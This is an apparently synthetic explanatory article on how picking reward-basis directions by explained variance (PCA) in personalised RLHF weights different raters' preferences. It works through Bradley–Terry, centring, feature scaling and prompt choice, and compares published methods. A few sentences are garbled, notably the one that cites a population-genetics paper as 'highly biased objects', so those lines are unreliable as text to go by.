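# How choosing reward bases by explained variance weights people's preferences

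## Shared reward bases and explained variance

A reward basis is a small set of reward functions that a machine-learning system mixes in different proportions to approximate what many people want from an AI model. In 2025, several research groups proposed such bases for large language models as a compromise between training one reward function for everybody and training a separate one for each person. A basis can capture only some of the ways people differ, and a common way to choose among them is to keep the differences that account for the most statistical variation. This choice affects whose preferences the model can represent, even before anyone votes on or averages those preferences.

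### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for adjusting language models to human preferences. A developer shows people called raters a prompt and two candidate responses, and each rater picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices, fits a reward model to them that gives every response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

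The step from choices to scores usually goes through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$, the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the rater picks the first about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%, and a gap of 0 lowers it to 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

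The reward gap between two responses measures how reliably a rater picks one over the other. Someone who always picks the shorter answer out of mild habit will get a larger gap than someone who cares a lot about length but judges it erratically. A rater's intensity is the size of their reward along a given direction, on whatever scale the method uses, and it is only loosely related to how much the rater cares about what that direction represents.

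### One model for everyone, or one each

If 70 of a hundred raters always prefer the long answer to a certain question and 30 always prefer the short one, a single reward function fitted to all their choices will score the long answer about 0.85 higher, because that is the gap at which the formula returns 70%. A hundred people who each chose the long answer seven times in ten would produce the same gap, so the reward function doesn't show that the raters were split into two camps. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare the practice to postulating one user whose preferences match the population's average. They also point out that when 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, always giving the more popular response leaves 49% of users unhappy all the time, while alternating in proportion leaves everyone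 unhappy about half the time. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents the problem as an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, and illustrates it with a language model that follows the majority group and ignores the minority.

This weighting matters because raters often disagree, and most of their disagreements don't seem to be mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual judgements from two public datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of responses. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found annotators on opposite sides in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements that they checked by hand, verbosity was a factor in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. Some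 disagreements therefore come from errors that one annotator caught and another missed, but most look like differences in taste or in how annotators read the prompt.

The same group then trained ordinary reward models on the data, using either every annotator's label or only the majority vote. Under both kinds of training, the models gave disputed pairs reward gaps much like those of agreed pairs, so a developer could not have told from the rewards which pairs were disputed. By the arithmetic above, training on every label should have given evenly split pairs a gap near zero.

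The obvious remedy is to train a separate reward model for each person, but each person provides too little data. A language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that record features of the text. A rater's reward vector records how much that rater likes or dislikes each feature, and the reward of a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching entry in the vector. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Its most varied set of real raters comes from PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. After filtering and splitting, that set has fewer than four training comparisons per person. Countless reward vectors fit so few comparisons perfectly but make conflicting predictions about the next one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues,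 2025) says that a separate model usually requires thousands of comparisons from each user, which is more than users are likely to provide.

### The shared basis

The way out is to assume that people's reward functions have parts in common. Rater $i$'s reward for response $y$ becomes

$$r_i(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(y)$$

where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are reward functions that all raters share and $w_{i1}, \dots, w_{iK}$ are the rater's own weights. The shared functions make up the reward basis, and their number $K$ is its rank. Data from all raters together go into learning the $\phi_k$. After that the developer freezes them, and a new rater needs only $K$ weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression with a handful of unknowns. Shenfeld's group estimates a newcomer's weights from 10 to 20 well-chosen questions, and Barreto and colleagues from about 30 comparisons. These two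 groups and the LoRe group arrived at the same architecture at about the same time, under different names.

For example, suppose one basis function scores length (1 for a long answer, 0 for a short one) and the other scores formality (1 for formal, 0 for casual). Three raters compare a long casual answer with a short formal one.

| Rater | Weight on length | Weight on formality | Reward, long casual | Reward, short formal | Chance of choosing long casual |
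|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Ben | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27% |

Ana and Ben have opposite preferences on length and don't care about formality, while Carla cares only about formality. If a fourth rater, Dev, picks long casual answers over short casual ones 73% of the time, his weight on length is 1. If he picks short formal answers over short casual ones 88% of the time, his weight on formality is 2. These two weights are enough to predict his choice between any two answers that differ in length and formality, including pairs he has never seen.

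Published descriptions often give the basis functions names of this kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples. A reviewer should not rely on these names. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out that if the weights may take any value, one can replace the basis functions with mixtures of themselves and adjust everyone's weights to match without changing any prediction. "Length plus formality" and "length minus formality" would work as well as "length" and "formality". The data can determine only the full range of reward functions that mixtures of the basis functions can produce. No setting of the weights can represent a rater whose preferences lie outside that range.

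It is uncertain how well the assumption of common parts holds for real people, despite the method's spread. In a trial with 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and the volunteers then preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's own answers 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). The basis in that trial came from simulated raters, as did most of the evidence in the early papers. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain in prediction from individual weights on two large sets of real comparisons, although their method did recover individual preferences they had planted in the data. They also report, from private correspondence with the LoRe group, that a preprocessing bug affected LoRe's published accuracies, so those figures are best left out of the argument.

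### Choosing the directions

I chose length and formality for the example. With real data, the developer has one reward vector per rater, in a space of thousands of dimensions, and has to find a few directions that describe these vectors. The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA). Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as a way to shrink a dataset while losing as little information as possible, by building new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance.

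PCA begins with centring, which means subtracting the population's average reward vector from each rater's own. What remains is the rater's deviation, the part in which that person differs from the average. Write $u_i$ for rater $i$'s reward vector, $\bar{u}$ for the average and $d_i = u_i - \bar{u}$ for the deviation. PCA then looks for $K$ perpendicular directions of unit length, the columns of a matrix $V$, that solve

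$$\min_{V^\top V = I}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert d_i - VV^\top d_i \rVert^2$$

The term $VV^\top d_i$ is the projection of the deviation $d_i$ onto the chosen directions, which is the closest approximation to $d_i$ that a linear combination of them can give. The formula defines the chosen directions as those that minimize the sum of the squared approximation errors over all $N$ raters.

Minimising that error is the same as maximising explained variance. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of each deviation equals the squared length of its projection plus the squared error. The deviations are fixed, so when PCA reduces the total squared error, it increases the total squared length of the projections by the same amount. Explained variance is the total squared length of the projections divided by that of the deviations.

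Ana, Ben and Carla have an average weight of 0 on length and 1/3 on formality. The squared deviations add up to 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 on length and 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 2/3 on formality. PCA loses nothing if it can keep two directions. If it can keep only one, it keeps length, which explains 92% of the variance. That figure alone would make the result look excellent, but the model now assigns all three raters the average taste for formality. Between two answers of equal length, it predicts that each rater picks the formal one 58% of the time, when the true figures are 50% for Ana and Ben and 73% for Carla. More data from Carla will not help, because the model can adjust only her weight on length, and the two answers do not differ in length.

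Centring is easy to skip, but skipping it changes the result. If all three raters also valued accuracy at 3, the uncentred squares on accuracy would sum to 27, and the leading direction would be almost entirely accuracy, even though the raters don't differ on it. A rank-1 basis would then also lose the disagreement between Ana and Ben.

The number of directions is often chosen by explained variance too. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six basis functions on a version of PRISM they had extended with synthetic judgements. The variance explained by each further direction also levelled off at roughly six, and they suggest using that point to choose the number of directions.

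Not all published methods run PCA on raters' reward vectors. For example, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA to differences between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses, without using the raters' identities. Other methods fit the Bradley–Terry model directly, and each must be analyzed separately to determine whether variance still affects its choice of directions.

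### The claim

This section examines the claim that picking directions by explained variance (variance weighting) decides which disagreements a model can express, and so favours some people over others. The claim is strongest when a basis feeds into a collective decision. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a LoRe basis once from a large initial dataset and reusing it to add annotators to a standing jury with little extra work. A social choice rule (a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision) then combines the jury's preferences. If Carla sits on such a jury with two further raters who are indifferent to length and have −1 on formality, the average on formality falls to −0.2. Length still explains most of the variance, 8 units against 2.8, so a centred basis of rank 1 keeps length and gives everyone the average on formality. Carla's ballot then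 goes to the casual answer, which she likes less, and counting the ballots fairly cannot correct this.

The component that explains the most variance does not necessarily reflect the majority's preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, reports that the first component in the method of Luo and colleagues "aligns with the majority preference", but the original paper says that this component has the largest variance and the highest overall accuracy. In the example with three raters, suppose Carla's weight on formality rises from 1 to 4. The squared deviations now sum to 10.7 on formality and 8 on length, so PCA keeps formality, and the model no longer captures the difference between Ana and Ben. Whether the first component follows the majority therefore depends on both the size of each group and the strength of its preferences.

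## Calculating how much each group counts

With three raters, raising Carla's weight on formality from 1 to 4 removed the dispute between Ana and Ben from the basis. The algebra below shows how large a group or its rewards must be before that happens. The derivation and worked figures are original unless a source is named, and can be checked by hand. They apply to ordinary PCA on reward vectors that are already known. The logistic losses used in most real training add further weights.

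### Share times squared intensity

Take one direction $v$ of unit length. The projection of rater $i$'s deviation onto it is the number $v^\top d_i$, and PCA picks the $v$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$S(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (v^\top d_i)^2$$

Each rater adds one term, the square of their deviation along $v$. A rater with a deviation of 2 adds 4, as much as four raters with a deviation of 1.

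Now sort the raters into groups. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the raters, and $m_g^2$ is the average squared deviation of its members along $v$, then

$$\frac{S(v)}{N} = \sum_g p_g\, m_g^2$$

A group's weight is its share of the population times its squared intensity, with intensity measured from the population's average. A group half as intense as another needs four times as many members to count equally. For a basis of rank $K$, the same expression is summed over $K$ perpendicular directions.

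A group's average squared deviation is different from the square of its average deviation. If half the group is at +1 and half at −1, its average deviation is 0 but its average squared deviation is 1, so disagreement within the group counts in full.

These contributions are easy to calculate from a finished analysis. In *Principal Component Analysis*, Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023) ran PCA on five social indicators for 149 countries and calculated the proportion of each component's variance that came from each country. They highlighted the countries that contributed more than the average of 1/149. A reviewer can do the same with raters to see whether a handful of people account for most of a direction's variance.

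### Two camps

Suppose a share $p$ of the raters have reward $a + b$ along some direction and everyone else has $a$. The average is $a + pb$. The first camp deviates from it by $(1-p)b$ and the second by $-pb$, so the variance is

$$p\,(1-p)^2 b^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 b^2 = p(1-p)\,b^2$$

Here $b$ is the distance between the camps. The smaller camp contributes most of the variance because the average lies closer to the larger camp. With $p = 0.1$, a tenth of the raters account for 90% of the variance.

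Population geneticists have studied this geometry because they use PCA to map how groups of people are related. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, found that with two populations, their relative sample sizes determine where each lies on the first component, with the larger sample nearer zero. Ma and Amos (2010), in *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis*, calculated positions for three equally related populations with 5, 10 and 100 members. The two small populations were at the edges of the plot and the large one was near the centre. A group of raters may therefore lie far from the centre because it is small, even if its tastes are no more unusual than other groups'.

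The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from pairs of raters who disagree. Variance is half the average squared difference between two raters drawn at random, and the chance of drawing one from each group is $2p(1-p)$. PCA therefore finds the direction along which the average squared difference between two random raters is largest.

### The hundred-rater example

Of 100 raters, 90 disagree about answer length. Forty-five of them give it a reward of +1 and 45 give it −1, while all 90 give a second feature 0. The other ten raters give length 0 and the second feature $b$. We start with $b = 1$, which makes the average reward 0 for length and 0.1 for the second feature.

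| Group | Share | Deviation on length | Deviation on second feature | Adds to length variance | Adds to second-feature variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer long | 0.45 | +1 | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| Prefer short | 0.45 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| The ten | 0.10 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The two features are uncorrelated across raters, so PCA's directions are the features themselves. Length explains 0.90 of the total variance of 0.99, or 90.9%. A developer who keeps directions until they explain 90% of the variance therefore keeps only length.

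To see who pays for this, calculate each group's retained share, the fraction of its squared deviation that survives projection. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, give the identity behind it: a group's squared error is its total squared deviation minus its squared projections. Stack the deviations of group $A$'s members as the rows of a matrix, also called $A$, and write $v_1, \dots, v_K$ for the kept directions. Then

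$$\text{retained share of } A = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert A v_k \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2}$$

Each of the ninety has a squared deviation of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, of which the basis keeps 1, or 99%. Each of the ten has a squared deviation of 0.81, of which the basis keeps none. The basis now gives all hundred raters the average reward of 0.1 on the second feature. If two answers have the same length and differ by one unit on that feature, the model predicts that every rater picks the higher-scoring one 52% of the time. The true figures are 50% for the ninety and 73% for the ten. The basis still explains 90.9% of the variance overall, because the ten account for only 8.1 of the population's 99 units of squared deviation.

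The result changes as $b$ grows. The second column of the next table gives the chance that one of the ten picks the answer with one more unit of the second feature.

| $b$ | Choice rate of the ten | Second-feature variance | First direction | Variance it explains | Ninety retain | Ten retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.09 | Length | 90.9% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.36 | Length | 71.4% | 96.2% | 0% |
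| 3 | 95% | 0.81 | Length | 52.6% | 91.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.44 | Second feature | 61.5% | 13.8% | 100% |

The order flips when $0.09b^2$ passes 0.90, at $b = \sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. At that value, the ten follow their own preference in 96% of choices, while the ninety, at ±1, follow their own taste in length 73% of the time. So ten people who choose very consistently can displace ninety who choose less consistently, and the calculation does not account for which group cares more.

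The 13.8% that the ninety retain in the last row is the small amount by which they all differ from the average on the second feature. At rank 1 and $b = 4$, the model captures none of the dispute about length and represents all ninety identically.

At $b = 4$, only a fixed rank of 1 does this damage. The first direction explains 61.5% of the variance, so a 90% rule would keep both directions, as would the 70% cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call common but subjective. Percentage rules do drop a group at other values of $b$, however. A 90% rule drops the ten when $b$ is below about 1.05 and drops the dispute about length once $b$ reaches about 9.5. With a 70% rule, the limits are about 2.07 and 4.83. Lowering the cut-off widens both ranges in which a group is lost.

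Real minorities usually share some tastes with other people, which makes the loss harder to spot. Suppose the ten also like long answers, at +1, and keep $b = 1$ on the second feature. The two features are now correlated, so the first direction is mostly length with a little of the second feature mixed in, and it explains 92.5% of the variance. The ten's retained share is 60%, which looks tolerable, but nearly all of it is their taste for length. On the second feature, the rank-1 model puts them at 0.20 instead of 1 and the 45 other lovers of long answers at 0.19 instead of 0, so it barely distinguishes the two groups. A reviewer should therefore check a group's error on the features that set it apart, as well as its overall retained share.

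### Where "majoritarian" misleads

PCA favours even splits rather than majorities, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the two camps are equal in size. It is 0.25 for an even split, 0.21 for 70 against 30, 0.09 for 90 against 10 and 0.0099 for 99 against 1. Exchanging the camps' positions leaves the variance unchanged, since the factor is the same for 10 against 90 as for 90 against 10. PCA can still seem to side with the majority at $b = 1$, where the ninety keep nearly everything.

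Reversing the numbers gives an extreme case. Suppose ninety raters have a taste of 1 for the second feature and are indifferent to length. The other ten are indifferent to the second feature and split evenly on length, five at +1 and five at −1. Length then has a variance of 0.10 and the second feature 0.09, so a rank-1 basis keeps the disagreement among ten people and drops the preference shared by ninety.

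The model is only slightly wrong about the ninety. It assigns both groups the average on the second feature, 0.9, when the true value is 1 for the ninety and 0 for the ten, who are indifferent. The ninety's retained share is still zero, because all of their small deviation from the average lies on the direction that PCA dropped. Retained share is a fraction and can look alarming even when the amount lost is tiny, so it should be reported with the average squared error, which here is 0.01 for each of the ninety and 0.81 for each of the ten.

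A preference that everyone holds with equal strength has no variance, so PCA will never choose it as a direction of disagreement, but it is included in the average. Majorities also get much of what they want from the average, before PCA selects anything. PCA then prioritizes the remaining disagreements by how evenly people are split and how far apart their preferences are.

A small group's direction can still come first if its preferences are intense enough. Suppose a share $p$ of raters have intensity $b$ on the second feature and the rest split evenly at ±1 on length. The variances are then $1-p$ for length and $p(1-p)b^2$ for the second feature, so the smaller group's direction comes first when $b > 1/\sqrt{p}$. The intensity must exceed 2 for a quarter of the raters, 3.16 for a tenth and 10 for one in a hundred.

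The share $p$ in these formulas is a share of the rater pool, which may be very different from the public. Recruiting twice as many raters like the ten, so that they make up a fifth of the pool, lowers their threshold from 3.16 to 2.24. In McVean's calculations for nine populations on a grid, the first two components reproduced the grid when the samples were equal in size but distorted it when they were unequal. McVean concluded that the only way to avoid the problem is to subsample until the groups are about equally represented.

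That advice is too optimistic. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* objects that McVean tested only a symmetrical arrangement of populations, and that equal samples still mislead when the groups contribute unequally to the covariance. The formula supports this objection, because equalising $p$ does not change $b$. For example, Samadi and colleagues found that PCA reconstructed photographs of women's faces with a larger average error than men's, and the gap remained when they drew 1,000 faces with men and women equally likely. Their paper and *A novel multi-objective-based approach to analyze trade-offs in Fair Principal Component Analysis* (Pelegrina, Brotto and colleagues, 2020) propose adjusted versions of PCA that even out such errors but increase total error somewhat.

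### Centring

All the figures so far assume centring. Without it, PCA works with squared distances from zero, and each direction's score becomes its variance plus its squared average. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, write this as

$$X^\top X = \bar X^\top \bar X + N\,\bar u\,\bar u^\top$$

where the rows of $X$ are the raters' reward vectors and the rows of $\bar X$ their deviations. They point out how easily the mistake happens. Standard functions that compute a covariance matrix subtract the average automatically. A developer who instead applies singular value decomposition (SVD), the usual shortcut for large datasets, directly to the data has to subtract it by hand.

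In the hundred-rater example, the mistake has little effect on the scores. The average is 0 on length and 0.1 on the second feature, so the scores go from 0.90 and 0.09 to 0.90 and 0.10, and the ten raters' threshold falls from 3.16 to 3. The effect is much larger if everyone also values accuracy at 3, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Carla. Accuracy then scores 9 out of a total of 10, and the first direction explains 90.1% of that total. A 90% rule would keep only this direction and drop both disputes, and the developer would see a figure almost identical to the 90.9% from the centred analysis.

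An informal remedy is to skip centring, discard the first direction as just the average, and keep the next $K$. Kim and You found support for this only as an approximation, when the average is large and the first direction coincides with it. With reward vectors, it can also remove a major disagreement. For example, if the hundred raters have an average reward of 3 on length, with the ninety at 4 and 2 and the ten at 3, and the second feature is as before, the first uncentred direction is almost entirely length. That direction captures both the raters' shared preference and their largest disagreement, so discarding it leaves a basis that represents the ten but omits the disagreement among the ninety.

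Textbooks don fully agree on whether centring is compulsory. Greenacre and colleagues call it mandatory, while Jolliffe and Cadima note that it may be considered inappropriate in some applications. For a reward basis, the answer depends on whether the model has a separate term for the population's average preferences. Without one, the basis must also represent that average, so an uncentred analysis makes sense but uses roughly one direction to do so. Eldagla and colleagues keep that direction free by fitting a population term alongside each rater's own deviation. When they want axes that a person can interpret, they apply SVD to the centred deviations alone.

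### The scale of the features

A reward is a weight times a feature, so a developer can shrink the feature and enlarge the weight without changing any prediction. Suppose the second feature runs from 0 to 1 in the hundred-rater example. If the developer records it from 0 to 0.25 instead, the ten raters' weight must rise from 1 to 4 to give the same rewards. Preferences and choices stay the same, but the variance of the weights on that feature rises from 0.09 to 1.44, and a rank-1 basis now drops the dispute about length. Shrinking the feature by any factor above 3.16 has this effect.

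Differences of this size occur in practice. Eldagla and colleagues built simulated raters from ten concepts whose scales in the response embeddings differed by up to a factor of five, or 25 after squaring. Ignoring these scales would also have spoiled their test population, because two raters who seemed distinct could have reward vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.95. The researchers therefore divided each concept's scores by their standard deviation across the responses, so that every weight measured the effect of a typical difference in that concept.

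Another common step is to standardise the variables before PCA. For reward vectors, this means dividing the weights on each feature by their standard deviation across raters. Greenacre and colleagues standardised their five country indicators because life expectancy, measured in years, would otherwise have dominated the analysis. In the hundred-rater example, standardising gives length and the second feature a variance of 1 each, so each accounts for 50% of the total and PCA favours neither, whatever the value of $b$. The size of the smaller group also stops mattering, because a feature on which only one rater in a hundred differs from the rest would have a variance of 1 too.

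So standardising across raters removes the weighting by evenness and distance for uncorrelated features, but it then weights every listed feature equally, which few people would defend. A developer who lists three measures of politeness and one of accuracy counts politeness three times and accuracy once. Standardising also gives features whose variation is mostly estimation noise the same weight as features on which raters really disagree. And with embeddings of thousands of numbers, which mostly don't correspond to nameable features, the result depends on which coordinates the embedding happens to use.

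### The choice of prompts

A better measure of the size of a disagreement is how much it changes rewards on actual responses. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt. Rater $i$'s deviation changes the reward gap between them by $d_i^\top \delta$, and its average squared effect over many pairs is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(d_i^\top \delta)^2\right] = d_i^\top C\, d_i, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\delta^\top\right]$$

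Shrinking a feature and enlarging its weight leaves this quantity unchanged, so the scale problem disappears. But $C$ depends on which pairs the developer chooses to include in the average.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses the same matrix, defined "under a chosen pairing distribution over options". Each pair consists of two options drawn at random from the whole collection for a domain, so the result doesn't depend on the pairs in a particular experiment. The paper uses this measure to test a basis whose directions come from reasons a language model gives for choosing one option over another. Fifteen such directions explain 6% of the variance between language-model responses, about a seventh of what fifteen PCA directions would explain. In moral dilemmas, ten directions explain 15%, or 58% of the PCA maximum.

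That variance is between options, not between raters, and the two can differ. Options may vary a lot in features that few people use to choose between them. When Wojtowicz and colleagues used each basis to predict the choices of about 450 people per domain, the directions with named meanings predicted choices better than PCA on moral dilemmas and matched it on films, despite explaining much less variance.

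We can see how the prompts affect the result for the hundred raters by setting $b$ back to 1 and assuming that two responses either differ by one unit on a feature or match on it, independently for the two features. A dispute's effective variance is then its variance across raters times the fraction of response pairs that differ on the disputed feature.

| Prompt collection | Pairs differing in length | Pairs differing on second feature | Effective variance, length | Effective variance, second feature |
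|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions | 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Tasks with a strict word limit | 4% | 50% | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| Second feature rarely relevant | 50% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.0018 |

With the mixed questions, length leads by ten to one as before. Under a strict word limit, the ten come first, even though the raters and their tastes are the same. The last row is probably the most common situation for a real minority. If the second feature is respect for a religious rule that matters in only 2% of pairs, length leads by 250 to one, and the ten would need a $b$ of nearly 16 to come first. They still disagree as strongly as before on the prompts where the rule matters.

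Plain PCA on reward vectors also has this dependence, because the developer has to estimate those vectors from choices. If the compared options never differ on a feature, the choices contain no information about how anyone values it. An estimation method that penalises large weights will then set everyone's weight on the feature to about zero, so the vectors given to PCA will not show that people disagree about it.

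The developer also has to decide whether $C$ should describe the pairs that raters judged or the prompts that users will send. PRISM consists of conversations on value-laden subjects, so disputes about values will weigh heavily in a basis built on it. If the finished model mostly answers programming questions, a basis weighted by its actual traffic might leave out those disputes, even for the few questions where they matter.

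## Finding which weights a training method uses

Few published methods run PCA on known reward vectors. Most learn the basis and the raters' weights together, directly from the raters' choices, by minimising a single formula called the objective. A reviewer can usually tell from this formula how much each rater counts.

For methods that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the main part of the objective has the form

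$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell(z_{ij}), \qquad \ell(z) = \log\left(1 + e^{-z}\right)$$

Rater $i$ made $n_i$ comparisons, and $z_{ij}$ is the reward gap that the model predicts between the response the rater chose and the one they rejected. The logistic loss $\ell$ is near 0 when the model confidently predicts the actual choice, 0.69 when it gives both responses equal probability, and large when it confidently predicts the wrong one. The factor $c_i$ sets the weights. Raters count in proportion to how many comparisons they made if $c_i$ is the same for everyone, and equally if it is $1/n_i$.

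### When the variance is between responses

Decomposed Reward Models, the method of Luo and colleagues, runs PCA on a pool of chosen-minus-rejected embedding differences without distinguishing raters, so it has no $c_i$. Each resulting direction serves as a reward function, called a head. The paper's pool holds 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and others by GPT models, and every comparison counts equally.

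Most of the variance here is between responses. Let $\delta$ be the difference between two responses' embeddings, taken in a fixed order, and let $s$ be +1 if the rater picked the first response and −1 if they picked the second. The chosen-minus-rejected difference is then $s\delta$, and PCA works on its covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\delta^\top\right] - \mu\mu^\top, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[s\delta]$$

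Because $s^2 = 1$, replacing every choice with a coin toss would leave the first term unchanged. The choices enter only through $\mu$, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which centring subtracts. So only the preferences that raters share affect the matrix, and they lower a direction's score.

Suppose the two responses in a comparison always differ by one unit on some feature, and raters pick the higher one with probability $p$. The variance on that feature is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 at 50%, 0.79 at 73% and 0.42 at 88%. It reaches its maximum both when raters split evenly between two camps and when nobody cares about the feature, because $p$ is 50% in both cases. In the hundred-rater example, length would have a variance of 1 and the second feature 0.998, whereas PCA on reward vectors gave 0.90 and 0.09. The order of the features would then depend almost entirely on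 how much the responses in the pool differ on each.

Luo and colleagues motivate PCA with an approximation to the logistic loss for small reward gaps, but the approximation doesn't favour high variance. The log-likelihood of a choice with gap $x$ is about $-\log 2 + x/2 - x^2/8$. After centring, the $x/2$ terms average to zero, which leaves minus one eighth of the variance along the direction, apart from the constant. Among directions of equal length, the likelihood is therefore highest where the variance is lowest. Their derivation doesn't determine the sign of the relevant constant, and they call the link approximate, so the case for the method has to rest on its results.

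Those results come from two benchmarks, RewardBench and five categories of Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). The next table uses embeddings from two existing reward models to compare an ordinary reward model, which has one trained head, with the best of the 100 PCA heads that explain the most variance. The number in brackets is the best head's rank by explained variance, counting from 0.

| Test set | Gemma-2B, trained head | Gemma-2B, best of 100 | Llama3-8B, trained head | Llama3-8B, best of 100 |
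|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% (0) | 86.2% | 86.9% (0) |
| RPR, overall | 71.4% | 73.5% (0) | 85.3% | 83.9% (0) |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% (9, 26) | 71.9% | 89.9% (10) |
| Narrative | 66.2% | 82.5% (12) | 83.8% | 91.2% (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% (12) | 87.5% | 98.1% (37) |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% (34) | 94.0% | 96.4% (0) |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% (9) | 89.3% | 95.2% (7, 37) |

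For both models, the first head is the best single head overall, but the best heads for humour and creativity come after the fifth, so a developer who kept only the first five would lose them. The first head probably does well partly because the embeddings come from models already trained to score responses, so they may vary most along whatever those models learned to reward.

The figures for single categories need caution, because the same test items were used both to pick the best head and to score it. Each RPR category has just over 80 comparisons. Fifty directions that guessed at random, together with their negatives, would have a best score of about 64% on that many comparisons. Luck therefore can't explain the 96.4% on humour, but it could explain the Gemma result on creativity, where the best head beats the trained one by 6.8 points and the standard error of a single score is about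 4. Which head is best is even less certain, since the best head for humour differs between the two models, and two heads tie in one of them. The paper's implementation also counts 50 directions and their negatives as 100 heads, so a head's number may not be the rank of its direction.

Random directions are a better control. Luo and colleagues mixed heads using five examples per RPR category. On Gemma-2B, accuracy was 71.4% with the trained head, 84.8% with a mix of 100 random heads and 90.0% with a mix of the PCA heads, so most of the gain came from having many directions to mix. On Llama3-8B, accuracy was 84.4% with the trained head, 87.5% with the better set of random heads and 93.1% with the PCA heads, so choosing directions by variance mattered more there. Neither comparison shows how well the heads serve a minority of people, because humour and creativity are categories of test items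 and the data don't record who cares about them.

*From Weights to Words* uses nearly the same matrix, but only to score a finished basis, not to choose directions by variance. To build the basis, Wojtowicz and colleagues sample pairs of options and have a language model write the same number of reasons for choosing each option and group the reasons into themes. The leading themes become 10 or 15 named dimensions. The language model then judges which of two options scores higher on each dimension, and a regression finds the matching direction in the embeddings. The basis therefore depends on which reasons the language model gives and how it groups them, and human raters have no weight at this stage.

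The named directions reach 47% of the PCA maximum for films and 53% for wines. Both scores fall between the low score for language-model responses and the higher one for moral dilemmas. A developer who tried several sets of names and kept the one with the best score would reintroduce variance weighting.

The variance itself is a questionable measure. Wojtowicz and colleagues pair options at random from the whole collection, so most pairs of language-model responses answer different prompts and differ mainly in subject. A real choice is between two answers to the same prompt, so much of this variance could never affect a choice. This may partly explain why the named directions score so low on responses.

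### Equal raters or equal comparisons

LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition both keep track of who made each choice, but they weight the raters differently. Bose and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell\left(w_i^\top \left[\phi(y_{ij}^{+}) - \phi(y_{ij}^{-})\right]\right)$$

where $y_{ij}^{+}$ is the response that rater $i$ chose in comparison $j$, $y_{ij}^{-}$ the one they rejected, $\phi$ the list of basis functions and $w_i$ the rater's weights. Dividing by $n_i$ gives every rater the same total weight. The price is that a single careless click by someone with four comparisons counts as much as fifty clicks by someone with 200.

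Eldagla and colleagues, who developed Reward Basis Decomposition, instead average over all $n$ comparisons in the dataset. They write each rater's weights as a shared part $\bar w$ plus a personal part $a_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell\left(\delta_{ij}^\top V(\bar w + a_i)\right) + \lambda_{\text{pop}} \lVert V\bar w \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_{\text{dev}}}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert V a_i \rVert^2$$

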